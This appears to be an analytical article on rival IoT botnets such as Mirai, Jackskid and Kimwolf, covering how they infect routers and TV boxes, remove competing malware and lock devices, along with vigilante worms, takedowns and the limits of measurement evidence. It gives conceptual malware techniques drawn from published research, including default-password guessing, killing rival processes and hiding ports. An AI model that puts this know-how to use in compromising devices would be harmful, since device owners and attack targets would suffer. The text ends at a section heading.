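# Rival botnets, vigilante worms and device-bricking malware: competition for insecure hosts

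## Why malware competes for insecure devices

Home routers, security cameras, video recorders and television boxes are small computers that are always connected to the internet, and many have poor security. Criminals take them over in large numbers, mostly to knock websites offline or to hide behind other people's home connections. Because several groups want the same devices, much of the malicious software (malware) written for them includes code to remove other malware. People with no plan to earn money have also released programs, some that fix a device's weak points and others that wreck the device so that nobody can use it. Police and courts intervene too, usually against the machines that criminals use to send commands to infected devices.

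A *host* is a device that runs malware or an AI agent. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from device to device without human help. A *botnet* is a group of infected devices, called bots, that one operator controls by sending orders from a *command server*. A typical order is to start a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of bots send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond to real visitors.

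### How the malware gets in

The best-documented case is Mirai, a botnet program that appeared in August 2016 and whose source code became public at the end of September. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, uses that code to reconstruct how Mirai spread. An infected device probes random internet addresses for machines that offer Telnet, an old service for logging in remotely. When one answers, Mirai tries ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of 62. If a login succeeds, it sends the device's address and the working password to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logs in, identifies what kind of system the device runs and installs a matching copy of the malware. The new bot contacts the command server and probes for further victims while it waits for orders.

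Mirai's crude method of trying passwords from a list worked because manufacturers sold whole product lines with the same factory password, which many owners never changed. Antonakakis and colleagues matched many of the passwords on the list to particular makes of camera, video recorder and router. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It is only partly a worm, because the loader that installs it on new devices runs on the operator's own equipment. Griffioen (2022) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* that Mirai and its descendants would die out if operators did not keep seeding new infections in this way.

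Malware also gets in through flaws in a device's software, some of which let an attacker run commands without a password. Manufacturers can fix such flaws with an update (a patch), but often don't. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, attributes part of the problem to ready-made software that chip makers supply and device makers build on without updating. In July 2026 more than 500,000 machines were still running Boa, a web server discontinued in 2005. Finding Boa on a machine does not prove that an attacker can get in. Owners can do little about Boa, because the device's software comes as one signed package that only the manufacturer can replace, and manufacturers release no updates for products past their support date.

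### Why a host is worth holding alone

According to *Worm War*, by Hilt, Mercês and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, two botnets' malware can run on one router without technical difficulty, but botnet owners fight because they do not want to share the bandwidth. An operator who sells attack traffic can send only as much from each router as the home connection carries. If two programs attack different targets at once over a line with 40 megabits per second of upload, each gets about 20. Processor time is also scarce on cheap hardware. Most of the Mirai bots that Antonakakis and colleagues observed sent probes at under 250 bytes per second, although this understates what the devices could do, since bots may have interrupted scanning to attack targets or try passwords.

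Operators probably have reasons besides bandwidth to remove rival malware, since it uses hardly any while idle. It can become active at any time and may carry its own removal routine, so an operator who leaves it in place risks losing the device altogether.

Using a device for one purpose can also make it less valuable for another. Besides selling attack traffic, criminals sell access to *residential proxies*, home devices through which others route traffic so that it seems to come from that home. Nokia's *One year later* (2026), written by a technology chief at the network-equipment maker, gives a price of up to $95 for two weeks' use of one American home address, against 30 cents for an Eastern European one. Much of that value depends on the address not looking suspicious. DDoS attacks are conspicuous, and Hilt and colleagues note that addresses seen in an active botnet often end up on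 security companies' blocklists. For months Nokia's analysts could not understand why proxy operators would let anyone use such valuable devices for attacks. In fact, the attackers had broken in without permission through a flaw in the proxy software.

Extra load can also alert the device's owner by slowing the connection. Censys observes that users often have no way of noticing a compromised router unless their internet connection suffers. If the owner restarts the router or throws it away, both operators lose it. Extra load plausibly leads owners to restart their routers, but the evidence for this is thin. Griffioen found that routers stayed infected for only 12 hours on average and that malware crashed on them comparatively quickly. However, an outside observer cannot tell whether a bot went silent because an annoyed owner unplugged the router or because the device failed by itself.

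For these reasons, some malware performs a *lockout*, removing rival malware from a host and closing the way in so that rivals cannot return. Mirai did this by killing competing programs and shutting down the remote-login service through which it had entered.

### Why the same device changes hands again and again

This kind of lockout lasts only until the device restarts. Mirai deleted its own file once it was running, and *Preparing for the next large-scale IoT botnet attack* (2021), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that Mirai's files sat in volatile memory, which a restart wipes. The device then reloads its original software, which restores the factory password and reopens the login service that Mirai had shut. *Reboot loss* is this removal of both the infection and the lockout, which leaves the device vulnerable again.

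*Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017) advises owners to restart an infected device, which clears most such malware, and to set a strong password to prevent another infection. If the owner only restarts the device, the same malware or a rival can infect it again.

Griffioen measured how long a device stays uninfected after a restart. The study used 7,500 *honeypots*, decoy devices that record attempts to infect them, and a large block of unused internet addresses that picked up the bots' probes. A flaw in Mirai's random-number generator made it possible to calculate from those probes when each infection began. In data from early 2018, reinfection took 1 day and 9 hours on average, with a standard deviation of more than four days, which suggests many quick recaptures and a few long gaps. Devices that malware had exploited before accounted for 88.5%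 of all new infections. The average reinfection time leaves out devices that were never reinfected, for instance because the owner had changed the password, so it describes contested devices better than all devices that restart.

Operators can keep control of a device after it reboots by writing their malware into its permanent storage or startup settings. APNIC reports that most of the malware in its analysis used the device's command shell partly for this purpose. But reinfecting the device may be good enough for an operator whose bots scan the whole internet all day.

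### The vulnerable pool

The *vulnerable pool* is all the devices that attackers can take over using the methods they currently know. A device that someone already controls stays in the pool if restarting it would open it to every attacker again. The pool is limited at any given moment, and Griffioen calls the battle among Mirai's variants "largely a zero-sum game", in which an operator gains devices mainly when others lose them.

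The pool of insecure devices changes over longer periods. In late November 2016 a Mirai variant began to exploit a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage home routers remotely, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000. The proxy flaw that Nokia describes exposed many more devices, including ones behind home routers that scans from the internet had not found. Attackers bought ordinary proxy access and told each proxy device to connect to itself, which let them reach a debugging service that required no password. In slides for a security conference, Nokia (2026) puts the number of exploitable devices since 2025 at 100 to 200 million, compared with about one million active bots at the peak of the earlier period. This comparison exaggerates the growth, because the first figure includes every device attackers could take and the second only those they had taken.

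New products also add to the pool of insecure devices. Some cheap streaming boxes and digital picture frames leave the factory with a backdoor installed, so a buyer who plugs one in adds a host to the network of whoever controls the backdoor.

Patching and replacement reduce the number of insecure devices. Antonakakis and colleagues think that prompt patching by Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, best explains why infections fell again after November 2016. Owners acting on their own have less effect. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports the results of a free web service that researchers at Yokohama National University and Delft University of Technology ran to check home devices in Japan. Among 114,747 users, it found 171 with an infected device and 417 with a vulnerable one. Of the 171, 67 came back for another check, and 59 of those (88%) had improved. Of the 417, 151 came back,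 and 75 of those (50%) had improved. Reboot loss would lead one to expect this gap, since switching a device off and on can be enough to remove an infection, but fixing the vulnerability takes more. Most users in both groups never returned, and what they did about their devices is unknown.

### Four actors

Criminals who compete for a device want to make money from it, so they need it to stay working and connected, and their infection to go unnoticed. An operator who has locked everyone else out can still rent the device to customers. Some botnets also cooperate. Nokia reports that an investigation of Aisuru, a large botnet descended from Mirai, and the botnets around it found five that worked together, shared tools and were designed so that the rest could survive if one was shut down.

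A *protective worm* also breaks into devices and closes the way in, but it leaves the host working, whatever its author's motive. Hajime, which blocked Mirai's entry points, is the best-known real example. *AntibIoTic* (2017) proposed a more elaborate worm that would remove other malware, notify the owner and secure the device if the owner did nothing. A reboot could remove this worm, as it can criminal malware, so it would either keep a list of vulnerable devices and reinfect each one as soon as it came back up, or alter the startup settings to survive the restart. Up to this point, a criminal lockout and a protective one look much alike from the network, and they differ in what the holder does with the device afterwards.

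*Bricking* malware damages a device's software or storage so that it no longer works, as BrickerBot did. If the damage is permanent, the device leaves the pool of vulnerable hosts and the owner has to pay for a new one. *Vigilante malware* is a protective worm or bricking program released without authority by people who claim to be protecting the public.

An authority acting under a court order has legal permission, which the other three lack, and usually targets the command server instead of the infected devices. Seizing the server is called a *takedown*. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a takedown on 19 March 2026 of Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure,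 while police in Canada and Germany acted against people suspected of running the botnets. A takedown does not repair the infected devices, which remain insecure and may still contain the malware even if it no longer receives commands.

### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

Six kinds of evidence bear on this contest.

- Code analysis shows what a program can do to a rival. It cannot show how often the program meets one, or how often the removal succeeds.
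- Network measurement uses honeypots and *network telescopes*, which are blocks of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic reveals scanning. Its great difficulty is counting, because home devices keep changing their addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues received Mirai's probes from 55.4 million addresses, although they estimate that the botnet never held more than about 600,000 devices at once. They avoided the problem by counting the machines that were scanning at the start of each hour. Devices that do not scan escape this method.
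- Botnet shutdowns come nearest to an experiment, but there is no comparison group, and other things change in the same months. Many of the figures come from companies that took part in the operation or sell protection against botnets. Censys, which followed Aisuru's command servers through a public database, warns that its figures give a direction and no precise count.
- Case histories of vigilante malware cover few episodes, and for motives they depend heavily on what anonymous authors chose to claim.
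- Mathematical models treat malware like a disease and calculate how devices pass between states such as susceptible, infected and recovered. The results depend on rates that the modeller has to supply. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) adds a technical worry about models that search for the best defence: common search methods can give different answers depending on the initial guess.
- The record of authorised clean-ups comes largely from the agencies that ran them. The Justice Department's announcement gives the number of infected devices before the operation of March 2026 and no figure for how many became clean.

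## How malware removes rivals and shuts them out

Analysts learn how malware removes or blocks its rivals mainly by reading its code. This is easy with Mirai because its source code is public. With most other botnets, they have to capture the compiled program, often with a honeypot, and work out its logic from the machine instructions. They can then list the steps the program attempts on each device it infects, often including the names of the rivals its author targeted.

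### Mirai's routine, step by step

Once Mirai is running on a device, it deletes its own file and replaces its name in the list of running programs with a random string, which makes it harder to find. It also ends the programs that use TCP ports 22 and 23, as Antonakakis and colleagues describe. A port is a numbered endpoint for network connections. Telnet normally uses port 23, and SSH, an encrypted alternative, uses port 22. Mirai then ends competing malware, including other variants of Mirai, a program called .anime, and Qbot, an older botnet program that guesses passwords on the same kinds of device.

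Mirai needs to both kill rival malware and close the login ports. A rival that is already running no longer depends on the login service, so closing the ports alone would leave it in place. If Mirai only killed the rival, the next bot to try the right password could reinstall it.

The code that shuts down rival malware is simple. Hilt and colleagues show that it searches the running programs for a piece of text, such as ".anime", and has the operating system end any program that matches. Anyone who copies Mirai can replace that text with the names of their own competitors.

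Closing the login ports also shuts out people who want to help. An owner needs the same service as a criminal to log in and change the factory password, and so does a technician trying to install a fix remotely. A protective worm that relies on Telnet can't get in either. Hilt and colleagues reproduce a criminal forum post about how Mirai also shields port 80, where a router's settings page usually sits, so the owner may be unable to open that page. Antonakakis and colleagues had trouble identifying infected devices because Mirai disabled publicly visible services, such as web pages, straight after infection, and their scans could no longer reach them.

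The owner can still clear Mirai by restarting the device, but nobody can do that remotely. So while Mirai runs, it keeps out people trying to fix the device remotely about as well as it does rival criminals.

### How the lockout lists grew

The first public version of Mirai could already remove rivals. Hilt and colleagues compared Mirai with Kaiten and Qbot, the two other code bases that criminals most often used for router botnets. Both are older than Mirai. Kaiten has been open source since 2001 and Qbot has been active since 2008, but only their later variants could remove rivals. One seller on a criminal forum advertised a "pretty good botkiller" among the features added to Kaiten. Mirai targeted Qbot, so Qbot's operators had an obvious reason to respond in kind, but Hilt and colleagues do not date the additions precisely enough to show that Mirai prompted them.

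The lists of rivals became very long. Momentum, a botnet program that Trend Micro described in December 2019, looks for 438 program names.

The lists of ports that malware closed also grew. In 2018 the antivirus company Avast compared the source code of seven Mirai variants that an anonymous Twitter account had released. All seven had a module that removed other malware and blocked remote access through Telnet, SSH and the web interface. Five also closed device-specific ports, which were used by Netis routers, a Huawei router, security-camera recorders and a service in a software kit from the chip maker Realtek.

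The extra ports make sense because a lockout works only if it blocks every route rivals know. If an attacker enters a Huawei router through a flaw in one of its services and then closes only Telnet, the next attacker can use the same flaw. Each new method of infection therefore gives operators another port to close. Flaws the malware's author doesn't know about stay open, as do any services the author needs to get back in.

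Saikin and Josho_V3 were the two variants that added no ports. Saikin had the longest password list of the seven, with 80 entries, only four of them also in Mirai's list. Avast concludes that an author who changes the passwords is targeting different devices. That would also reduce competition, since there is less need to evict Mirai from devices it can't enter, but the code doesn't show whether the author intended this.

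These seven variants are not a representative sample, because one person chose which code to release. Avast identified him as someone calling himself Scarface, who also rented out a botnet and posted videos of himself taking over other people's botnets. One of his victims was the operator of Akiru, a variant with the longer list of ports. He presumably took over the whole botnet at once rather than device by device, and closing ports on individual devices does little to prevent that.

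Much of the code for removing rivals is also second-hand. According to Hilt and colleagues, renting a Qbot botnet cost as little as $5, and modified versions of Qbot or Mirai started at $30. Packages that combined a private variant, server setup, a bot killer and a password-guessing tool could cost more than $150. Many operators probably never chose the rivals on their lists. A listed name shows that some earlier author considered that botnet a competitor, but the current operator may never have encountered it.

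### Earlier fights on Windows computers

Malware authors fought over ordinary computers long before Mirai. In early 2004, the email worms Mydoom, Bagle and Netsky were spreading at the same time. Netsky variants deleted the settings that made Mydoom and Bagle start with Windows, Bagle variants did the same to Netsky, and the authors left insults for each other in their code. Removing a rival did little to keep it out, because the worms arrived mainly as email attachments that people opened. After Netsky removed Bagle from a computer, the user could catch Bagle again from the next message.

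By 2010, rival malware operators were competing to steal bank passwords. SpyEye, a kit for building password-stealing malware, had an option called "Kill Zeus", named after the kit that then dominated the market. Malware built with this option tried to remove Zeus from each computer it infected.

### Android TV boxes in 2026

Much of the recent competition is over cheap Android TV boxes. Attackers usually get in through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a debugging service they reach through residential proxies. Some boxes ship with ADB switched on at port 5555, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Nokia Deepfield (2026), Nokia's DDoS defence unit, describes in its slides a "land rush" after this method was shown to work, with the botnets Katana, CECbot and Drifter all appearing in March 2026.

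Android identifies each installed app by a package name, so an attacker can remove a rival much as an owner would uninstall an app. In *The invisible warzone*, a talk scheduled for the Virus Bulletin security conference on 14 October 2026, Davila, Navarrete and Santos report that these botnets' installation scripts contain routines for uninstalling rivals' packages. One competitor, Lorikazz, turns TV boxes into residential proxies, so its operator wants the same boxes as the DDoS botnets, whose attack traffic can disrupt the proxies.

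The most detailed evidence concerns Jackskid, one of the four botnets in the police operation of March 2026. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) analyzed more than 80 samples of it. This was made easier because the operator mistakenly released a test version with more than 300 function names still readable, including those of the module that kills competitors. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast also captured installation scripts from different dates, which show how the lockout developed over about seven weeks.

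On 23 January 2026 the installer was a single command that downloaded the bot and blocked three ports, including the one for ADB. By 22 February it also uninstalled four other packages, two of which belonged to the botnets Snow and Lorikazz. Two days later a new script searched the memory of running programs and ended those that used files no longer on disk. Mirai deletes its own file to avoid detection, so rivals could find it this way. From 11 March the scripts removed more competitors, for a total of six rival packages, and moved ADB to a different port.

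Moving the service to a new port is more useful to Jackskid's operator than closing it, because the operator can still get in while rivals who try the usual port find nothing. Some of the scripts save the new port in a setting meant to survive a restart. With Mirai, a restart gave every attacker the same chance again, but Jackskid's operator may keep an advantage until rivals learn the new port, which they can do by reading the script.

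Jackskid also monitors an infected device for rivals. It has the operating system report each new program as it starts, and Nokia Deepfield and Comcast found that it can kill a competitor within milliseconds. It also disables netcat, a small networking tool that many of these installers use to download malware. Jackskid's own scripts use netcat too, so the bot disables it only after they have finished using it.

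In April 2026, analysts at the security company Hunt.io found the files of xlabs_v1, another botnet descended from Mirai, on a server that its operator had left open to the public. They described the files in *xlabs_v1 DDoS-for-Hire IoT Botnet Exposed*. Before it contacts its command server, xlabs_v1 looks for running programs that have a network connection and are not on a list of permitted programs. It freezes these so that they can't react, then kills them. A separate routine kills any program using port 24936, which Hunt.io's analysts take to be a sign of one particular rival.

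However, xlabs_v1 does not install itself to survive a restart, so its operator has to break in again through ADB whenever the bot stops. The bot is designed to shut down after the operator orders it to measure its connection speed, which determines the price customers pay for it, and it sends back the result. Although xlabs_v1 removes rivals, it leaves ADB open to them, so a competitor could infect the device before the operator does.

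Katana is less well documented publicly. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) summarises research that Nokia Deepfield published on 18 March about a new botnet on tens of thousands of TV boxes. Its operator installed apps to keep control of the boxes and aggressively removed competing malware. FastNetMon does not name the botnet, but the date and description fit Katana. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast report that Jackskid's scripts also remove Katana, although the package name they give for Katana is missing from their table of removed packages.

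According to Jérôme Meyer, a researcher at Nokia Deepfield, Katana carries a compiler and uses it to build a rootkit on the device. A rootkit alters the operating system to conceal other software. If the rootkit hides Katana from the list of running programs, rival malware that searches that list would miss it. It is not known whether the operator intended the rootkit to hide Katana from rivals or only from security researchers.

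### How malware recognises a rival

Searching for names is easy, but operators can change names quickly. Jackskid's operator used nine package names in four weeks, so a competitor's list of them would soon have been out of date. A Mirai variant described in ELLIO's *[watchdog]*, from March 2026, instead looks for a fingerprint calculated from the contents of a rival's file. Renaming the file doesn't change the fingerprint, and the variant is very unlikely to kill the wrong program. But any change to the file's contents does change the fingerprint, so the rival's author can avoid detection by releasing a slightly altered version.

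General rules catch rivals that the malware's author has never seen. For example, xlabs_v1 treats any program with a network connection as a rival unless it is on a list of permitted programs. This rule could also kill software that a TV box needs, such as a streaming app, and the owner might then unplug the box. A complete list would reduce this risk, but it is hard to compile one that covers the many makes of TV box.

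### Who the rivals are, and whether removal works

Jackskid's scripts uninstall older versions of Jackskid to update it, so a name on a removal list does not always belong to a rival. Links between the botnets make it even harder to tell which ones are competing. Of 28 Jackskid samples from March 2026, 23 contained an encryption key previously known from Aisuru and used a command server that an Aisuru sample also used. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast suggest that the two operations may have been merging, or that both had obtained the same private code. Meyer says that campaigns that had looked independent turned out to share infrastructure. Davila and colleagues found that Lorikazz reuses the command system design of Kimwolf, another TV box botnet, but could not tell whether the same operator was behind both.

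Some of the hostility between botnet operators is real. The test version of xlabs_v1 contains an abusive message about a rival offshoot called "xlab 2". Someone, probably from a competing botnet, also published a parody of a well-known security blog, claiming to expose Jackskid's operator. These episodes are better evidence of a feud than a list of rival malware to remove, which an operator may have copied.

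Analysts can also misread the code. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast describe the file name jilcore.6.so in one passage as a decoy that helps Jackskid detect researchers' test systems. In another passage they include it in a list of rivals to kill, and in a table they add that the bot may use the names on that list to identify itself. The absence of a removal routine from a bot's code also proves little, because the routine may be in a separate program. Unit 42 describes no such routine in version 7 of Kimwolf, but that version relies on separate programs to get into devices. Jackskid's uninstall routines are in its installation scripts, so anyone who examined only the bot would have missed them.

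Even when read correctly, a script's removal commands do not show how often removal succeeds. In March 2026, Nokia Deepfield and Comcast recorded a Jackskid script trying to uninstall Snow and an older version of Jackskid from a device that had neither, which produced only error messages. The script runs the same clean-up on every device, so counting the attempts would greatly overstate how often Jackskid encounters Snow.

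A high success rate at removing rivals from each device would also not show which operator gains overall. If every operator can evict every other and nobody closes the way in, the last one to reach a device controls it, and the operator who scans fastest may do better than the one with the longest list of rivals to remove. The operator of xlabs_v1 may know how this works out, because each bot reports its kills to the command server. Hunt.io's analysts found the code that sends those reports, but the files left on the open server did not include the totals.

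## What network measurements show about who holds the devices

Operators don't disclose how many rival infections they remove, so outsiders must infer who holds the devices from network traffic. Infected devices probe for new victims, try passwords, look up the address of their command server and attack targets. Researchers can count infected devices from their probes, while login attempts and address lookups can also help identify the strain or operator.

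### How researchers counted Mirai

Antonakakis and colleagues combined these kinds of traffic from July 2016 to February 2017. Their network telescope covered 4.7 million addresses, about one in 900 on the internet. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise. The sequence number in a packet that opens a connection is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was probing. The telescope received 116.2 billion such packets, whereas chance would have produced about 86 in the whole dataset.

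A bot that sends five probes a second to random addresses hits a telescope of this size about once every three minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues ignored anything slower and counted a bot as gone after 20 minutes without a probe. By this measure, Mirai reached 11,000 devices within ten minutes of its first wave on 1 August 2016, and the number initially doubled about every 75 minutes. After the plateau and the November peak described earlier, it had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

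All of Mirai's variants sent the same kind of probe, so Antonakakis and colleagues could not use the telescope to tell one operator's bots from another's. To do that, they collected 1,028 Mirai samples from honeypots and a public malware repository and extracted the names of 67 command servers. They then searched for those names in records of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses, because a bot has to look up its command server's name there before it can connect.

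### The router flaw of November 2016

The jump to 600,000 came from devices that Mirai could not enter before. On 26 November the telescope began receiving Mirai probes for port 7547, which internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. Until then infections had been concentrated in South America and Southeast Asia. Within two days several European providers, including Eircom and TalkTalk, were among the ten most infected networks. By 10 December they had dropped back.

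The most likely cause of the fall in infections is Deutsche Telekom's patch, which the company could send to customers' routers automatically. Infections still fell only gradually, perhaps because each router had to restart before the patch took effect. If so, restarting helped the defenders here, because it both removed the malware and activated the fix.

Mirai also shrank in the places where it first spread. Between 21 September and the end of February, the number of infected devices fell by 38,589 at Telefónica Colombia, a drop of 98.5%, and by about 90% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT. Such steep falls on single networks suggest that the providers intervened, but it is hard to tell from the telescope data whether they replaced customers' routers or merely blocked Telnet traffic. Blocking Telnet leaves the devices insecure, so they would be exposed to infection again if the provider lifted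 the block.

### How the original botnet lost its lead

The DNS records revealed 33 clusters of command servers that shared no infrastructure. The largest had 112 domain names and 92 IP addresses, and the smallest was a single machine. This separation suggests that different operators ran the clusters, although Antonakakis and colleagues could not link each one to a different person.

They estimated the clusters' relative sizes from the number of lookups at one large American internet provider. Cluster 1 was the original Mirai botnet, which had attacked the hosting company OVH and the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. It was the largest in late September and early October 2016, but by mid-October, two weeks after Mirai's source code became public, clusters 2 and 6 had overtaken it.

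New features did not determine which botnets grew. Cluster 6 had the highest daily total, 61,440 lookups, although its samples showed no sign of development. Cluster 23 kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th out of 33. Cluster 2 did develop, and was among the clusters that adopted the router exploit.

Antonakakis and colleagues call lookups no more than a hint of size. Half of Mirai's bots were in South America and Southeast Asia, where an American provider sees little of the traffic. The lookups were also daily totals, so they cannot show whether clusters 2 and 6 took devices from cluster 1 or found their own. There is better evidence that the operators were hostile to one another, since 47 of the 484 addresses used by Mirai command servers were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

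### Following a device from one strain to the next

Griffioen could follow individual infections in data from early 2018. The study first appeared as a conference paper, *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen and Doerr, 2020). The study's honeypots ran for six weeks on home, cloud and company networks and recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 hosts.

Many of these attempts identified the strain, because Mirai sends a test command containing its own name after trying a password, and many people who copied the code replaced that name with one they chose. Griffioen found 39 names, including MIORI on 75,249 hosts, MIRAI on 62,235 and JOSHO on 23,487. The label MIRAI probably covers several operators, since anyone who left the name unchanged would be counted under it.

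Griffioen could date each infection because Mirai picks its targets with a random-number generator whose starting value, or seed, can be guessed. The seed is based on the current time, two process numbers and a clock reading. In theory it has 94 unpredictable bits, but in practice it has only about 32, few enough for a computer to try every possibility. The correct seed reproduces the bot's sequence of targets and contains the time the bot started, to the second. Griffioen treated an infection as over when its probes stopped arriving.

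Most devices, about 175,000, carried a single strain throughout the study, while about 28,000, or 14%, switched strains at least once. This fits with the earlier finding that most new infections were on previously exploited devices, because the same strain often recaptured a device after a restart. These recaptures took an average of 1.5 hours, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general. Griffioen suspects that operators watch for bots that go silent and use the saved password to get back in, but could not confirm this from outside the botnets.

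The 14% figure may be too low. A home router often receives a new address when it restarts, which is also when a rival is most likely to take it over. If the address changes between two infections, the router can be mistaken for two devices that were each infected once.

Griffioen also found more than one strain running at the same time on 8.9% of infected devices, which gives some idea of how often lockouts fail. Mirai looks for Telnet on ports 23 and 2323 but closes only port 23, so devices that use port 2323 stay open to rivals. Griffioen never found a rival running alongside MASUTA or SORA, which seem to have corrected this mistake.

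### Whether Mirai could survive without its operators

Griffioen claims that Mirai would die out without reseeding, partly because new infections barely outnumber clean-ups. On an average day, 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 became clean. Griffioen puts the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected device causes, at 1.0033. If that number falls below 1, the malware infects too few new devices to replace those it loses. Griffioen does not explain the calculation in the chapter, and dividing the two daily averages gives about 1.016, but both figures are only slightly above 1.

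The measured reproduction number is just above 1, which would normally be just enough for the malware to sustain itself, but it includes infections that operators started from their loading servers. Without those, it would probably fall below 1. Thousands of bots probing random addresses should bring in new devices at a steady rate, but Griffioen saw strains grow in sudden bursts. The honeypots also recorded logins that used the right password at the first attempt, shortly after a bot somewhere else had guessed it. These logins came from the loading servers, which can return to any device on the operators' lists.

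This reasoning is plausible, but Griffioen does not report how many infections came from reseeding, and nobody has observed Mirai without it. Any established infection that has run out of free devices would also be expected to have a ratio near 1, because it can gain devices only about as fast as they become available. In August 2016, when no other Mirai strain held the devices, the number of infections doubled in little more than an hour. The 2018 ratio therefore reflects a shortage of free devices and is a poor guide to how Mirai would spread through a new population.

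If Griffioen is right, a botnet's size depends on its operator's continuing effort as well as its code. Almost all the strains relied on a few central servers to load the malware onto devices, and the servers Griffioen identified stayed active throughout the study. Only two strains had bots install the malware themselves.

### Niches and copying

Large botnets have an advantage when a device restarts, because more of their bots are searching for it. Griffioen found a correlation of −0.501 between a botnet's size and the time it took to capture a device that another strain had held. This correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation between strains, not half as Griffioen says.

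A small botnet can avoid this race by using passwords that the others lack. AKUMA had 17 username and password pairs that no other strain tried, including one for a mobile router popular in Japan, and its infections were concentrated in Japan. MASUTA had only one such pair, for an old video recorder. MASUTA captured 2,645 devices in Vietnam in one day and grew from 810 bots to 3,455.

Some strains also seem to run better on certain networks' devices. On one provider's network, MIORI infections lasted 106 minutes on average and MASUTA infections 32 minutes, while infections by the protective worm Hajime lasted nine times the network's average. The devices went down at different times, which rules out a power cut or a coordinated clean-up. Griffioen concludes that malware often crashes the devices it infects. An operator can therefore lose devices to bad programming as well as to rivals.

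The passwords a botnet uses to break into devices soon turn up in rival botnets. Griffioen recorded when each password first appeared in a strain and which strains used it later. Small strains reused many passwords from other strains, and much of what Cult added had appeared earlier in JOSHO. MIORI reused a few passwords from MIRAI, which reused none from other strains. The order of appearance does not prove who copied whom, since two authors could have used the same public list. Either way, once several strains have the password for a device, they compete for that device.

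Some operators also avoid researchers. OWARI never contacted the honeypots on the company network, while MIRAI, MIORI and JOSHO probed all the networks. A large network operator checked how much the study had missed by comparing its own traffic records for one day with the honeypots' list, and found only 2.9% more addresses guessing Telnet passwords. This suggests that the honeypots missed few Telnet attackers, but the comparison did not cover malware that spreads in other ways.

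### From cameras to TV boxes

*Revisiting Mirai* (Ali, 2024) describes Mirai as still a major source of scanning traffic, although the main botnet has become less active. However, the largest botnets can now recruit devices that random scanning never reaches.

According to Meyer, in *The €30 attack box*, the botnets behind today's largest attacks no longer scan for exposed devices and instead recruit from proxy networks with more than 100 million home devices. Home routers normally reject connections from outside, but the proxy flaw described earlier gets the botnets past them because the proxy software opens its connection from inside the home.

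*The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026) shows how quickly botnets grew once they had this route. In early 2025, the largest DDoS botnet that Nokia Deepfield had tracked was RapperBot, with 30,000 to 50,000 bots. By the middle of the year Aisuru had 300,000 to 500,000, partly because it absorbed RapperBot's devices after a police operation. Late in the year, Kimwolf had about 3 million. Over 12 months, the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks on a given day rose from 1 million to 8 million.

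The role of proxies is clearest in Kimwolf's growth. The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) reports measurements by Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen. In early October 2025, the number of new Kimwolf bots rose by 300% in one week, and the total reached 800,000 by the middle of the month. Black Lotus Labs found nearly all the bots from this surge for sale on a single residential proxy service.

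Even with a pool this large, the operators who arrived in March 2026 went after the same TV boxes and, as their installation scripts show, removed one another's malware. A possible reason is that they all used the same few proxy services and the same open debugging port, so they kept finding the same devices. Each device had also become more valuable for attacks. Meyer reports that the average bandwidth of North American bots rose from 275 to 482 megabits per second between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025.

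Kimwolf overtook Aisuru in attack traffic in November 2025, but this was probably not a defeat for Aisuru. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* describes how Black Lotus Labs downloaded a malicious file twice in one day from the same server. The first copy connected to Aisuru's command servers, and the second, eight hours later, connected to a new domain that turned out to be Kimwolf's. Meyer also sees signs of a shared operator. So some of the apparent turnover between botnets may be one group moving its devices to new software.

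### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the same botnet differ widely. Black Lotus Labs saw Aisuru grow from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 bots a day in September 2025, but Nokia Deepfield had already estimated 300,000 to 500,000 by the middle of the year. For Kimwolf, Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* cites the security company Synthient's estimate of more than 2 million, while Nokia Deepfield estimated 3 million. Root.cz's *Botnet AISURU/Kimwolf vytvořil rekordní DDoS útok o síle 31,4 Tbps*, covering a quarterly report by the internet company Cloudflare, gives up to 4 million for Kimwolf and Aisuru together.

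Part of the disagreement comes from companies counting on different dates and counting different things. A company may count every device that has ever been infected, those that contact a command server on a given day, or those that take part in attacks. Counts of IP addresses can also be too high when home connections change address, as happened with Mirai, or too low when several infected devices share one connection and appear as a single address.

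Researchers could correct for some of this with Mirai because they had its code and could publish their methods. The companies that track Kimwolf explain much less. Meyer says Nokia Deepfield uses traffic records, laboratory analysis and reverse engineering, but the slides do not define an active device or explain how the company handles changing addresses. *The $30 Trojan horse* (2026), another version of the talk, shows the daily number rising from 1 million to 5 million instead of 8 million. The two versions may use data from different months.

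The growth is hard to dispute, since even the lowest estimate for Kimwolf is many times Nokia Deepfield's figure for RapperBot. Finer comparisons are less reliable, particularly when they rest on DNS lookups. At the end of October 2025, a domain used by the Aisuru and Kimwolf operators ranked above Google in Cloudflare's list of the most popular domains, although Google has far more users than any botnet has bots. Cloudflare removed the domain from the list. A bot that repeatedly looks up its command server's address can produce more lookups than many people using a search engine.

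## What happens to the devices when one botnet is shut down

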